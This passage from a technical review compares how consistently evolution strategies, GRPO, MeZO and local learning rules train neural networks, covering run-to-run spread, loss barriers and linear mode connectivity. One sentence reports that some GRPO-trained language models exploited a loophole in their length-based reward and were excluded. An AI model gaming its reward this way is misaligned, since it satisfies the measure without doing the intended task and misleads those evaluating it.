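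Two features of the experiment exaggerate this contrast. Le and Cao stopped each run once its test accuracy reached 99.4%, which keeps the accuracies close together. Certified robustness also falls steeply around the chosen limit, from an average of 81.6% at ε = 0.006 to 22.3% at ε = 0.008. At that rate, a spread of 28.9 points corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in the size of change a network can withstand, roughly a seventh of the limit.

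The differences between the digit networks are still real. When Le and Cao split the 100 images into halves, the networks' scores on the two halves had a correlation of at least 96.6%. They repeated the experiment with images of frost on Mars and found standard deviations of 4.9 to 11.8 points, but the correlation between halves fell as low as 31.1%, so evaluation noise could explain much more of the spread.

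### Evolution strategies compared with GRPO

The main claim about ES is that it gives more consistent results than reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues based this claim on an experiment in which they trained a 7-billion-weight language model to give short answers, using either ES or Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a gradient-based reinforcement learning method. They used four seeds per setting and 1,000 training iterations.

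The task was very small, with two training prompts (a sum and a question about whether penguins can fly) and eight test prompts. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each test prompt. The reward depended only on how close a response's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. They rescaled it so that 1 meant the lengths matched and 0 meant they differed by 2,000 characters.

The two ES settings scored 0.889 ± 0.004 and 0.919 ± 0.008, and the two comparable GRPO settings scored 0.911 ± 0.038 and 0.881 ± 0.062. Average response length varied by about 8 to 16 characters between ES runs and by about 76 to 124 characters between GRPO runs. Qiu and colleagues report that GRPO's standard deviation was 15.5 times as high as that of ES, but this figure divides the larger GRPO value by the smaller ES value. Dividing the smaller GRPO value by the larger ES value gives a factor of about 5.

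They also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model, which grows as the model's output probabilities move away from the original ones. It was 0.274 ± 0.096 and 0.813 ± 0.212 for ES, against 1.591 ± 0.811 and 1.384 ± 1.187 for GRPO. As a share of the average, the spread was 26% to 35% for ES and 51% to 86% for GRPO, so the advantage of ES is smaller here than it is for reward. Qiu and colleagues also left out GRPO models that had exploited a loophole in the reward, so their table omits one way GRPO runs can differ.

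They attribute the result to where each method adds noise. GRPO explores by sampling each token at random, and the effects build up over a long response. In ES, one random change to the weights determines the whole response, which they argue makes the training signal less noisy. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) provide a second comparison, on more substantial tasks, in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. They trained a 4-billion-weight model on the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, mathematics, chemistry and reading comprehension in turn, with 200 training examples per task and three seeds. The table shows accuracy on Countdown, the first task, throughout the sequence.

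| Stage of training | Countdown accuracy, ES (%) | Countdown accuracy, GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.78 ± 0.20 | 17.22 ± 2.11 |
| After Countdown | 74.52 ± 0.70 | 69.17 ± 4.86 |
| After mathematics | 75.40 ± 0.31 | 70.32 ± 3.49 |
| After chemistry | 72.67 ± 1.03 | 70.65 ± 4.01 |
| After reading comprehension | 64.87 ± 8.78 | 70.50 ± 3.77 |

Immediately after training on Countdown, the GRPO runs varied about seven times as much as the ES runs. But the GRPO evaluations were also noisier. Before training, all the runs have identical weights, so any spread must come from evaluation, and in the first row that spread is 2.11 points for GRPO and 0.20 for ES. For mathematics, the untrained model scored 61.40 ± 0.35 in the ES table and 66.20 ± 4.01 in the GRPO table. Hoy and colleagues describe a single protocol with greedy decoding, which doesn't explain why the same model's scores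 vary so much more in one table than in the other.

If evaluation noise stays the same after training, we can roughly correct for it by subtracting its variance from the variance between runs. This leaves about 4.4 points of training noise on Countdown for GRPO and 0.7 for ES. On mathematics, measured just after training on it, about 4.3 points remain for GRPO and 0.2 for ES. The gap between the methods is still sizeable, but three runs per method are too few to determine its size.

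Hoy and colleagues also list a single accuracy for each model trained on only one task. On Countdown, with the same number of iterations, ES scores 75.1% and GRPO scores 74.5%. These scores are nearly equal, whereas the averages over three seeds differ by more than 5 points.

GRPO doesn't always vary this much. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), it scored 48.4 ± 0.46 with a 1.5-billion-weight model and 58.9 ± 0.44 with a 7-billion-weight one, each over three training seeds. These scores average 32 sampled answers per problem over six mathematical benchmarks, which removes much of the evaluation noise but also makes a failure on a single benchmark harder to see. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) separately measures the variation from training seeds and from evaluation seeds for GRPO and several variants, and finds little from either. The instability in the two ES comparisons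 may therefore be partly due to their tiny training sets or to particular settings. Neither of these GRPO studies includes ES, so they don't show which method would be more consistent under the same conditions.

### Agreement on the trained task and drift elsewhere

The pattern reverses in the last row of the table. After training on three further tasks, the ES runs differed by 8.78 points on Countdown, more than twice the spread of the GRPO runs. The ES models had scored similarly on the task they had just learned, but they retained different amounts of it after later training.

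Hoy and colleagues measured this drift by computing, after each stage, how far the model's output probabilities had moved on the task just trained and on the other three. They added up the movement on the trained task over the sequence, did the same for the average movement on the other tasks, and divided the second total by the first. A ratio near zero means that outputs on the other tasks moved little compared with those on the trained task. The ratio was 0.533 ± 0.407 for ES and 0.228 ± 0.108 for GRPO. ES therefore drifted more on average. It also varied more between seeds, with a spread equal to 76% of its average, against 47% for GRPO.

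ES had the more variable ratio, but GRPO produced the largest single shift in the underlying figures. When the ES runs trained on mathematics, their outputs on chemistry shifted by between 0.272 and 1.276. When the GRPO runs trained on chemistry, the median shift on reading comprehension was only 0.038, but one run shifted by 4.431. The ratio can hide such a case. One GRPO run also shifted by 3.738 on chemistry itself, and if this was the same run, as seems likely, dividing one large value by the other partly cancels them out.

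Hoy and colleagues attribute this drift to ES moving randomly in directions that are irrelevant to the current task. This would explain why ES scores can be so consistent despite such noisy perturbations. Most of the noise doesn't affect the score, but it can still affect untested abilities, like the unscored output in the two-well example.

### Zeroth-order methods

Most evidence on MeZO, the memory-saving two-point method, comes from small additional checks in studies of other questions. The cleanest is in *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026), which repeated MeZO with three perturbation seeds and kept the other settings fixed. A 7-billion-weight model classified the sentiment of film reviews with 92.43% ± 0.20 accuracy, and an 8-billion-weight model scored 64.37 ± 0.88 on a reading task. The choice of random perturbations therefore made little difference to the final scores.

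The same work also tested a version that perturbs only one layer, which greatly reduces the number of directions in which the weights can move. The spread between runs fell from 0.88 to 0.42 on the reading task but rose from 0.20 to 0.52 on the sentiment task. With three seeds, neither change is strong evidence of an effect, and together they provide no evidence that the number of perturbed weights controls how much the score varies.

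The form of the perturbation may matter more. *Elucidating Subspace Perturbation in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) fine-tuned a 13-billion-weight model with three seeds on four tasks. MeZO-BCD and LoZO both use only loss values, but MeZO-BCD gave consistently strong results, while LoZO had relatively high variance and sometimes did worse on two of the tasks.

Runs can also agree because they all fail. *Trust the Direction, Search the Step* (2026) adapted MeZO to reinforcement learning in which an automatic checker scores the answers. In two settings, the runs from all three seeds started with some correct answers and ended with none. Possible causes include noisy updates, weak reward signals and sensitivity to the learning rate, but the experiments didn't separate them. A standard deviation of zero here reflects consistent training failure and can't show which of several good solutions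 MeZO would reach.

Other MeZO studies use a single seed, so they don't measure the spread between runs. *OAT-Rephrase* (2025), which rewrites training examples to suit MeZO, fixed the seed at 0 throughout. It argues that differences between paired runs must reflect the method or the data because the runs share optimiser noise. But rewritten examples give different loss values, so the two runs take different steps from the start even with identical perturbations. Another seed could produce a larger gain, a smaller one or none.

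The MeZO results are consistent with the small spread that Qiu and colleagues found for ES, as expected from the algebra connecting the two methods. But both sets of results come from fine-tuning, where every run starts from the same pretrained weights, so they don't show how much ES or MeZO would vary if the starting weights were random too.

### Local learning rules

For local rules, the clearest evidence comes from recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and feed their activity back into themselves. In *Beyond accuracy*, Liu, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) compared backpropagation through time, the standard gradient method for such networks, with three rules designed to be biologically plausible. The three were e-prop with symmetric feedback, a rule that sent the error back through random weights, and a rule that added local signals between cells. All three leave out parts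 of the gradient that a real neuron would have no obvious way to compute.

Liu and colleagues trained many networks from different random starting weights on three tasks: reading handwritten digits pixel by pixel, generating a pattern, and deciding whether two stimuli separated by a delay match. Training accuracy was mostly similar across the rules. The three local rules had larger generalisation gaps (training accuracy minus test accuracy) on average, and their gaps varied more from run to run.

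Their explanation depends on the curvature of the loss at the final weights. In a sharply curved valley, a small shift in the loss surface, such as one caused by new data, raises the loss a great deal. The networks trained by local rules ended in more sharply curved places, and curvature was significantly correlated with the generalisation gap, though the relationship was loose. To see why local rules might end there, write the approximate gradient ĝ as a part along the true gradient g and an error e at right angles to it:

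ĝ = ρg + e

The number ρ gives the relative length of the step along the gradient. In these experiments, it was between about 0.02 and 0.3. A run can't settle in a valley if its steps overshoot the bottom and carry it away, so the learning rate η limits how sharp a final valley can be. Under simplifying assumptions, including a single output and zero training error, Liu and colleagues prove that the largest curvature λ at the end of training satisfies

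λ < 1/η for the exact gradient

λ < 1/(|ρ|η) for the approximate one

With ρ = 0.1 and the same learning rate, the limit is ten times higher. This is only an upper limit, so the local rule may end in a flat or a sharp valley, which is consistent with the wider spread between runs. The theorem doesn't determine which seeds end in which kind of valley.

Raising the learning rate does not solve the problem, because it also enlarges e. When the researchers scaled up a local rule until its progress along the gradient matched that of backpropagation, the network's values soon overflowed. When they instead shortened backpropagation's steps by the factor ρ, its curvature became similar to that of the local rule and its generalisation got worse. This is good evidence that step length accounts for much of the difference. It also suggests that some of the variability attributed to local rules would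 appear in gradient training with a very small learning rate.

The argument doesn't apply directly to ES. ES updates also contain a large error at right angles to the gradient, but the smoothed objective penalises sharp solutions if the perturbations are large enough. This might make generalisation more consistent, but Liu and colleagues didn't include ES in their experiments.

In *Can Biologically Plausible Temporal Credit Assignment Rules Match BPTT for Neural Similarity?*, Liu, Yang and Cueva (2025) compared the internal activity of trained networks with recordings from real brains. At equal task accuracy, e-prop produced networks about as similar to the recordings as backpropagation through time did. The architecture and the initial conditions could affect this similarity more than the learning rule. This suggests that how a run starts can affect the trained network's representations.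 But initial conditions may include deliberate choices, such as the overall size of the starting weights, as well as random differences between seeds.

In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained small image classifiers with backpropagation, feedback alignment, predictive coding and a Hebbian rule based on pulse timing, using five seeds for each, and measured how well the networks' activity matched human brain scans. In the early visual areas V1 and V2, the standard deviation across seeds was between 0.001 and 0.006. The average match in V1 was 0.027 for the pulse-timing rule, 0.022 for backpropagation, 0.012 for predictive coding and 0.009 for feedback alignment. The larger differences between rules exceed the variation across seeds, but the 0.003 gap between predictive coding and feedback alignment is within the range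 of those standard deviations.

Other sources of error had larger effects than the choice of seed. After Leutenegger fixed a fault in the evaluation and reran the networks, the V1 score for predictive coding fell from 0.039 to 0.012, a drop several times the largest spread across seeds. Predictive coding now scores below backpropagation, whereas in *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment*, described earlier, it had kept more of the untrained network's match than backpropagation did. According to a revision note, the main result, that an untrained network matches V1 better than a backpropagated one, depends on how the analysis scales the network's activity. Test accuracy is available for only one seed, so the study also can't show whether the rules differ in how much their accuracy varies. Two of the local rules trained only the convolutional layers, and backpropagation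 trained the rest.

### Score, behaviour and representation

Agreement between runs doesn't always weaken from scores to behaviour to representations. The three Greek reasoning models of Kirouane and Petrocheilos differed in their scores, but their behaviour was stable in one respect, since all three reasoned almost entirely in Greek. The weakest run lost about 20 points on logic questions and failed to write its answer in the requested form 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two.

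A likely reason is that every reasoning example in the training data was in Greek, so the data determined the outcome. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, the data didn't determine whether a model should use syntax or overlapping words, and the runs diverged. Le and Cao's digit networks weren't trained for certified robustness, and Hoy and colleagues' ES runs weren't rewarded for keeping earlier skills. In these cases, runs varied most in properties that training didn't directly constrain. This is an inference from a handful of experiments, and the unstable logic scores show that including a skill in the training data doesn't always make it consistent across runs.

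If the inference is right, the small spread in ES and MeZO scores is weak evidence that these methods produce the same model each time. The most informative test would be to repeat the BERT experiment with ES and MeZO, fine-tuning one pretrained model many times and changing only the perturbation seed. Each resulting model would then be tested on sentences for which syntax and word overlap give different answers. Most ES runs might learn the same strategy if its solutions are flatter, or the runs might split between the two strategies, as they did with gradient training.

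Representations are harder to compare, because the measuring tools can vary too. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break a model's activity into separate features. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features matched across seeds on identical data. It also cites work by Nasermoghadasi in which the strongest of 146 statistically significant features ranked first in only one of five runs. Such disagreement may come partly from the autoencoder, since it is also trained. According to the same paper, studies that report how reinforcement learning changes a model's internals haven't compared those changes with the differences between repeated runs. To attribute a difference between ES and GRPO at this level to the learning rule, a study would need repeated runs of both methods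 and repeated fits of the autoencoder to each model.

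## Linear mode connectivity: do runs end in the same region?

ES runs can score almost the same on one task and still diverge on others, so similar scores don't show whether two runs found the same solution. Experimenters can also compare the runs' weights by testing networks at several points along a straight line through weight space from one trained network to the other. The two runs are linearly mode connected, and lie in the same basin, if all these networks perform about as well as the endpoints, but they lie in different basins if performance collapses partway.

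### The barrier and the forking test

Each network on the line has weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of trained weights and α runs from 0 to 1. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, defined the barrier as the highest error on the line minus the average error of the endpoints:

barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

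E can be the error on the training set or the test set, and the same formula works for loss. In the two-well example, gradient descent ends at −1 or +1, where the loss is zero. The midpoint is 0, where the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1.

Some researchers subtract the value interpolated between the endpoints instead of their average. The two versions agree when the endpoints perform equally well. But if the endpoint errors are 2% and 6% and the error rises evenly between them, the formula above gives a barrier of 2 percentage points, while the interpolated version gives zero.

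The forking test uses the barrier to find when in training chance stops affecting which region a run ends in. Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies and trained both to the end, with the images in different orders and with different random alterations, such as shifts. They measured the barrier between the finished copies at 30 points on the line, averaging over nine combinations of starting weights and data orders, and counted a network as stable if the barrier was below 2 percentage points. The copies share only their starting weights when k is zero, and they are identical when k is the last step, so the barrier is then zero.

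| Image classifier | Training data | Barrier in test error when forked at the start | Share of training after which forked copies connect |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | Under 1 point | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | Error rises to random guessing | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Error rises to random guessing | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Error rises to random guessing | 16% |
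| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Error rises to random guessing | 20% |

For the four larger networks, data order determines the basin only early in training. A late fork also leaves the copies less time to separate, which could produce the same pattern. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained every ResNet-20 and VGG-16 pair for the full number of steps after the fork, and the barriers were indistinguishable from those measured without the extra steps. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 became stable later when measured on training error than on test error, and Inception-v3 did not become stable on training error at any fork point they tried.

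*Model Merging* (2026), a text on combining trained networks, still uses the forking test and the barrier as its basic tools. It describes the outcome after the stable point as lying in a fixed, linearly connected region.

The test can distinguish runs only if the path between them is straight. Earlier work had found curved low-loss paths between image classifiers trained from different starting weights, and Frankle and colleagues expected such paths to exist between all the networks they examined. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, have since found them between independently trained image generators and between models that match images to text. If nearly every pair of runs has a curved connection, finding one reveals little about path dependence. Theory offers limited help in interpreting the results because, according to Yunis (2026) in *From the Loss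 Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, the common theoretical explanations do not account for mode connectivity.

### Barriers between networks that compute the same thing

A barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. For example, a network might have inputs u and v and two hidden ReLU units, which pass on positive values and block negative ones. Unit 1 receives u and has an outgoing weight of +1, while unit 2 receives v and has an outgoing weight of −1. A second network with the same units in the opposite order gives the same output for every input. Halfway between the two networks, both units receive the average of u and v and both outgoing weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input.

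Rescaling can do similar damage. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 leaves its contribution unchanged. At the midpoint between the original and rescaled versions, the incoming weights are 5.5 times the original and the outgoing weight is 0.55 times the original, so the unit contributes about three times as much as it should. The error grows without limit as the scaling factor increases. In *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025) also derive cases in which the barrier between two perfect solutions has no upper bound.

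The same work proves that in linear networks with l layers and square, invertible weight matrices, the perfect solutions fall into 2^(l−1) separate pieces, whatever the width. For example, the weights of a two-layer network of width one must satisfy w₁w₂ = 1, a curve with one branch where both weights are positive and another where both are negative. The work also proves that when the hidden layers have at least two units, relabelling the units is enough to bring any two perfect solutions into the same piece, though the path between them may be curved.

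For ordinary nonlinear networks, it is only a conjecture that all the solutions SGD finds are linearly connected once the hidden units are suitably relabelled. Zhao and colleagues credit this conjecture to Entezari and co-workers. Algorithms that match the units of two independently trained networks can, in some cases, remove nearly all of the loss barrier between them. Yao and colleagues conclude that a linear connection typically requires either such alignment or shared early training.

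If the conjecture were true without exception, different seeds would mostly give the same solution with its hidden units in a different order, and barriers between runs from different starting weights would be weak evidence that the runs behave differently. Runs that fork from a trained network are easier to interpret because their hidden units already have roles at the fork, so a later barrier is less likely to come from units having swapped places.

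### When a barrier separates different strategies

Some barriers coincide with differences in behaviour. Zhao and colleagues cite *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja and co-workers, 2022), in which language models without a linear connection generalised differently. They also cite a result by Lubana and co-workers that networks without a linear connection rely on different attributes of their inputs.

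Juneja and co-workers studied transfer learning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a new task, so their result suggests that starting from a pretrained model does not guarantee that runs will be linearly connected. The 100 BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues would be a good place to look for loss barriers, because they started from the same pretrained weights, yet some of the resulting models used syntax while others ignored word order.

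The reverse inference is less safe, since two connected networks can still behave differently. In the forking experiments in *Flat oceans*, Lanzillotta and Hofmann (2026) copied partly trained digit classifiers into pairs of "siblings" and trained the two siblings in each pair to epoch 500 with different batch orders. They compared 16 pairs of fully connected networks and 15 pairs of convolutional ones. Most siblings had low loss along the whole line between them, while independently trained networks had much larger barriers. Along some lines, however, the outputs on test images changed noticeably even though loss and error stayed steady.

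These results are preliminary, and the criterion for a connection was generous. It allowed the loss on the line to exceed the interpolated value by up to ten times the average endpoint loss. This margin is still small for networks whose training loss is close to zero.

The work mainly examines "flat oceans" as a possible reason for such connections. A flat ocean is a large region of weight space in which a network's outputs on a given data set stay the same or almost the same. The region is convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and two networks in one flat ocean must therefore be connected. Siblings shared many of the directions that leave their outputs unchanged. In the convolutional networks, the shared fraction rose from 60% for a fork at epoch 50 to about 75% for forks at epochs 200 and 250.

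Flatness cannot fully explain this connectivity. Lanzillotta and Hofmann projected the displacement between two siblings onto the flat directions of one, then projected the result onto the flat directions of the other. On average, this left 33% of the displacement's length in fully connected networks and 44% in convolutional ones. Most of the separation was therefore in directions that were not flat for both siblings, yet the loss along the line between them usually stayed low.

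### Adam and SGD from the same start

The choice of gradient-based optimiser can determine whether two runs connect. Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, forked small networks at the start of training and compared SGD with Adam, which gives each weight its own step size. Their first experiments used linear networks trained to recognise handwritten digits.

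| Network | Optimiser | Learning rate | Barrier in test error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four linear layers | SGD | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Four linear layers | Adam | 0.001 | 0.07 |
| Four linear layers | Adam | 0.005 | 47.74 |
| Eight linear layers | SGD | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Eight linear layers | Adam | 0.001 | 73.78 |
| One hidden ReLU layer | SGD | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| One hidden ReLU layer | Adam | 0.001 | 0.06 |
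| One hidden ReLU layer | Adam | 0.005 | 2.86 |
| One hidden ReLU layer | Adam with warm-up | 0.005 | 0.23 |

Altıntaş and colleagues attribute the larger barriers to Adam's adaptive steps, but the table shows that the learning rate matters too. In the four-layer network, lowering Adam's rate from 0.005 to 0.001 removed almost all of the barrier. Warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first 5% of training, reduced the barrier in the ReLU network from 2.86 to 0.23 points. The large effect of this early change fits the finding of Frankle and colleagues that the first part of training determines which basin a run ends in.

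Barriers also grew when units shared weights, as they do in convolutional networks, and when the images were harder to classify. So if ES runs are less connected than gradient runs, the cause may be the absence of a gradient, but it could also be the step size, the treatment of the first few steps or the task.

### ES from random starting weights

The first direct test of ES came from research on lottery tickets. The lottery ticket hypothesis is that a large network with random starting weights contains a small subnetwork, a "winning ticket", that could match the full network's accuracy if trained alone. To find one, researchers train the full network, remove the smallest weights, reset the rest to their starting values and repeat.

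In gradient training, Frankle and colleagues found that very sparse subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy, making them "winning tickets", only when they were stable to data order, meaning that runs with different data orders ended in linearly connected solutions. In the larger networks, stability required resetting the subnetwork's weights to their values from early in training instead of their random starting values. The ResNet-50 subnetwork became stable 5.5% of the way through training, well before the full network did.

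One explanation is that a lottery ticket works by leading the network back to the solution the ticket was pruned from. The weights left after pruning would then contain information about one particular basin. ES is a good test of this idea because its noisy updates might not return the network to the same basin each time.

Lange and Sprekeler (2023), in *Lottery Tickets in Evolutionary Optimization*, looked for tickets on nine control tasks, mostly with simulated robots, and three image tasks. They used several kinds of ES and removed 20% of the remaining weights in each round. On most tasks, the surviving starting weights trained better than equally sparse random ones. The tickets also helped with a different kind of ES, on a related task or in gradient training, so what makes them trainable is not specific to one learner.

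Many of the ES methods learn a separate noise scale for each weight as well as the centre. A large scale means the weight can vary a lot without harming the score. Lange and Sprekeler used this to improve the pruning by removing the weights that were smallest in size relative to their noise scale. The resulting tickets remained trainable with even fewer weights.

Lange and Sprekeler then tested connectivity on handwritten digits by interpolating between the solutions from different pruning rounds. Gradient solutions from the early rounds connected with almost no loss of test accuracy. Solutions from ARS, the only ES variant tested, had small barriers even between early rounds, but they connected better once the networks were very sparse. They conclude that ES tickets work without returning to the same basin.

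Sharp minima don't seem to cause these barriers. Moving the trained networks' weights in random directions showed that the ES solutions were flatter than the gradient solutions, and the difference grew as the networks became sparser. The difference between Adam and SGD doesn't easily explain the barriers either, because the gradient runs used Adam and did connect.

Accuracy dropped steeply between ES and gradient solutions. Part of this barrier comes from the weights being generally larger after gradient training. As the rescaling example shows, a difference in scale can create a barrier even between networks that compute the same function. The barriers between ES rounds are better evidence that ES runs diverge, but they come from one ES variant on an easy task. Successive rounds also differ in which weights remain, so this was not a clean forking test.

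### ES and GRPO from a shared pretrained model

Hoy and colleagues got the opposite result in the second direct test. They interpolated between the ES and GRPO versions of their 4-billion-weight language model and found no significant barrier after any of the four tasks. Accuracy changed smoothly along the line, and the intermediate models often matched or beat the endpoints.

The ES and GRPO endpoints were far apart in weight space. After the first task, the ES model was 87.28 units from the pretrained model and the GRPO model was 1.00 unit from it. After the fourth, the distances were 173.00 and 1.84. Across the four checkpoints, ES had moved 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO. The two displacements were almost at right angles, with a cosine between 0.0001 and 0.0003. About 88% of the weights barely changed under GRPO, compared with 2% to 4% under ES.

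These distances limit what the interpolation can show. GRPO moved so little compared with ES that the line between their two models is nearly the line from the ES model back to its starting point. The test also used only five points, including the endpoints. After the first task, neighbouring points were about 22 units apart, or 22 times the distance GRPO had moved, so the test could easily miss a narrow dip in accuracy close to the GRPO model.

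The researchers also measured accuracy rather than loss. Accuracy depends only on the final answers, so the model's probabilities could get worse along the line without changing it. Sampling error alone is about one percentage point on the three tasks with 2,000 test questions and about two points on mathematics, which had 500. The test can therefore rule out a collapse like the one Frankle and colleagues found, but not a shallow barrier.

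### Why ES travels so far

Hoy and colleagues explain the long distances as a random walk, and the formula follows from the ES update in a few steps. Suppose the reward doesn't depend on the weights at all, so that the differences between copies are pure chance. The update to any one weight is

(α/N) Σ zᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is now the noise that copy i received in that weight. Each εᵢ has variance 1 and, under this assumption, is independent of the scores. The variance of the update is therefore (α²/N²) Σ zᵢ². Standardising the rewards forces Σ zᵢ² to equal N, which leaves α²/N. Adding this up over all d weights gives the expected squared length of one step, α²d/N. Because the steps are independent, their expected squared lengths add up too:

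expected squared distance after T steps = α²Td/N

Standardisation rescales even meaningless differences in reward to the same size as meaningful ones, so the walk continues at the same pace when there is nothing left to learn.

For this model, α was 0.00075, N was 30 and d was about 4 billion. With T = 100, the formula gives a squared distance of 7,500, or a distance of 86.6. The table compares the prediction with the measured distance after each task.

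| Total ES steps | Predicted distance | Measured distance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 |

The formula has no fitted parameters, yet every prediction is within 1% of the measurement. In separate runs of 500 steps, the squared distance grew 3.6% more slowly than predicted for this model and 2.4% faster for a 3-billion-weight model from another family. The large weight matrices followed the formula closely, but the small sets of weights that rescale activity between layers did not. Many of these moved quickly at first and then levelled off, as they would if the task held them in place. GRPO's total distance levelled off within about 50 steps.

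In the theory, ES and gradient training make similar progress in the few directions that affect the reward, and nearly all of the extra movement in ES is in flat directions, where the loss hardly changes. A straight line between the two solutions therefore runs mostly along these flat directions, so there is no loss barrier between them.

The size of the perturbations may also help explain why performance doesn't drop along the line. Each perturbation had a scale of σ = 0.0015 per weight, so every perturbed copy lay about 95 units from the centre. After 100 steps, the centre had moved only 87 units from the pretrained model. ES can learn only if copies at that distance still answer some of the questions, so the model must tolerate random displacements of this size fairly well. By the fourth task, however, the centre had moved 1.8 times as far as a single perturbation, and the linear connection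 still held.

The measured cosines fit the theory less well. If ES had made the same useful movement as GRPO and added noise, the cosine between their displacements would equal the ratio of GRPO's displacement length to ES's. After the first task that ratio was 1.00 to 87.28, or about 0.011, but the measured cosine was more than 100 times smaller. At the later checkpoints the cosine was about 40 to 60 times smaller than the ratio, so ES had moved only 1% to 3% as far along GRPO's direction as GRPO had.

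This overlap is small but probably not accidental, since two random directions in 4 billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.000016. Hoy and colleagues obtain a cosine of the right size by assuming that about 100 directions matter to the task, and leave a more principled estimate of that number to later work. The overlap may be small because much of GRPO's movement is unnecessary for the task, or because ES and GRPO improve the model in partly different ways. In the second case, the lack of a barrier means that the two sets of changes are compatible, not that the two methods found the same solution.

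### Does the pretrained start explain the difference?

The two ES tests may have given different results because one started from random weights and the other from a shared pretrained model. Results from gradient training give this some support. Image classifiers forked from the same run connect once they have shared enough early training, and Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that SGD solutions connect when they start from the same pretrained weights. Fine-tuning a pretrained language model resembles a very late fork, because the model has already been through nearly all of its training.

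A shared start is not enough by itself to connect runs. Lange and Sprekeler reset the weights that survived pruning to the same starting values before every round, but the ES solutions still had barriers between them. In gradient training, it matters that the shared weights have already had some training, although even this has exceptions if the transfer-learning result of Juneja and co-workers holds generally. Pretraining is not always necessary either, because LeNet runs connected from random weights.

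In the digit experiments, gradient training and ES both began from random weights, but only the gradient solutions connected in the early rounds, so the start can't explain the difference. A pretrained start may therefore hide this difference between learners, perhaps by placing every run in a region so broad that even the ES walk doesn't leave it.

But the two ES tests differ in much more than their starting points. One used small image classifiers trained from scratch over thousands of steps. The other used a language model with 4 billion weights, which changed by only about 0.001 to 0.003 each on average. The classifier test compared ES runs with each other and with gradient training, while the language model test compared ES only with GRPO.

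Size alone could account for part of the contrast, because larger networks tend to have more flat directions. In Lanzillotta and Hofmann's fully connected digit classifiers, the directions that left the outputs unchanged made up 6.7% of the second layer's weights when layers were 32 units wide and 87.9% at 256 units. These networks were trained with gradients, so the figures show only that width can create flat directions. The pretrained start remains the most plausible explanation, but neither experiment varied it alone.

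### Zeroth-order methods and local rules

The random-walk formula doesn't apply directly to MeZO, even though MeZO and ES are algebraically related. MeZO multiplies each random direction by the measured slope without standardising it, so its step length is roughly the learning rate times the slope times √d. Where the loss is flat, the slope is near zero and the model hardly moves. ES steps stay the same length there because ES rescales the rewards.

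MeZO should therefore wander less than ES as training converges, although its steps still point mostly in irrelevant directions while the slope is large. It also takes far more steps, so its weights could still end up far from where they started. This is a prediction from the form of the update. A study could test it by recording how far the weights move in runs with different perturbation seeds and interpolating between the final weights.

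Connectivity tests on networks trained by local rules are hard to find. Direct feedback alignment (DFA) would be a good rule to test, because its feedback matrices influence which of several equally good solutions a network reaches. Two runs could share their starting weights and data order but use different feedback matrices. If there was a barrier between them, but none between runs with the same matrices, that would show that the feedback matrices determined which basin the runs reached.

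### A forking test for evolution strategies

The most useful missing experiment would start pairs of ES runs from checkpoints of increasing age. The checkpoints could come from one language model's gradient pretraining, ranging from random weights to the finished model. The two runs in each pair would use the same task and data but different perturbation seeds. The loss barrier between the two resulting models would show whether the perturbations determined which basin each run ended in. Pairs of gradient runs from the same checkpoints would provide the comparison.

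If shared pretraining explains the connection, the ES barrier should be large for early checkpoints and vanish for later ones. If the learner also matters, ES pairs should need a later checkpoint than gradient pairs before they connect. Another series could train with ES from random weights and fork runs from those checkpoints, to show whether ES has an early unstable phase of its own or keeps changing basins throughout the run.

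The task should give a graded score from the start of training. A model with random weights would fail every arithmetic puzzle, so all the copies would earn the same reward and ES could not tell which changes to the weights helped. Predicting the next word does give a graded score, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* has shown that ES can train a small language model from scratch. The loss on that task would also reveal shallow barriers that accuracy misses.

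The test also needs to control for the distance between the copies. According to the random-walk formula, two ES runs end √(2α²Td/N) apart after T steps of separate training. If the total run length is fixed, copies forked later train separately for fewer steps and end closer together, which could lower the barrier by itself. Training every pair for the same number of steps after the fork avoids this. Repeating the test from one checkpoint with larger and smaller step sizes would show how much distance alone affects the barrier.

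The random-walk account predicts that two ES runs from the same finished pretrained model, after 100 steps with the settings of Hoy and colleagues, should lie about 122 units apart and about 87 units each from the start. Averaging their weights would partly cancel the independent noise and leave the midpoint only about 61 units from the start. If both runs had made the same useful changes, the midpoint would keep those changes with less noise than either endpoint, so it should perform at least as well as they do. A clear barrier between the runs would mean that different seeds had led ES to incompatible solutions despite the shared starting point.

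## How feedback signals and local rules select among equivalent solutions

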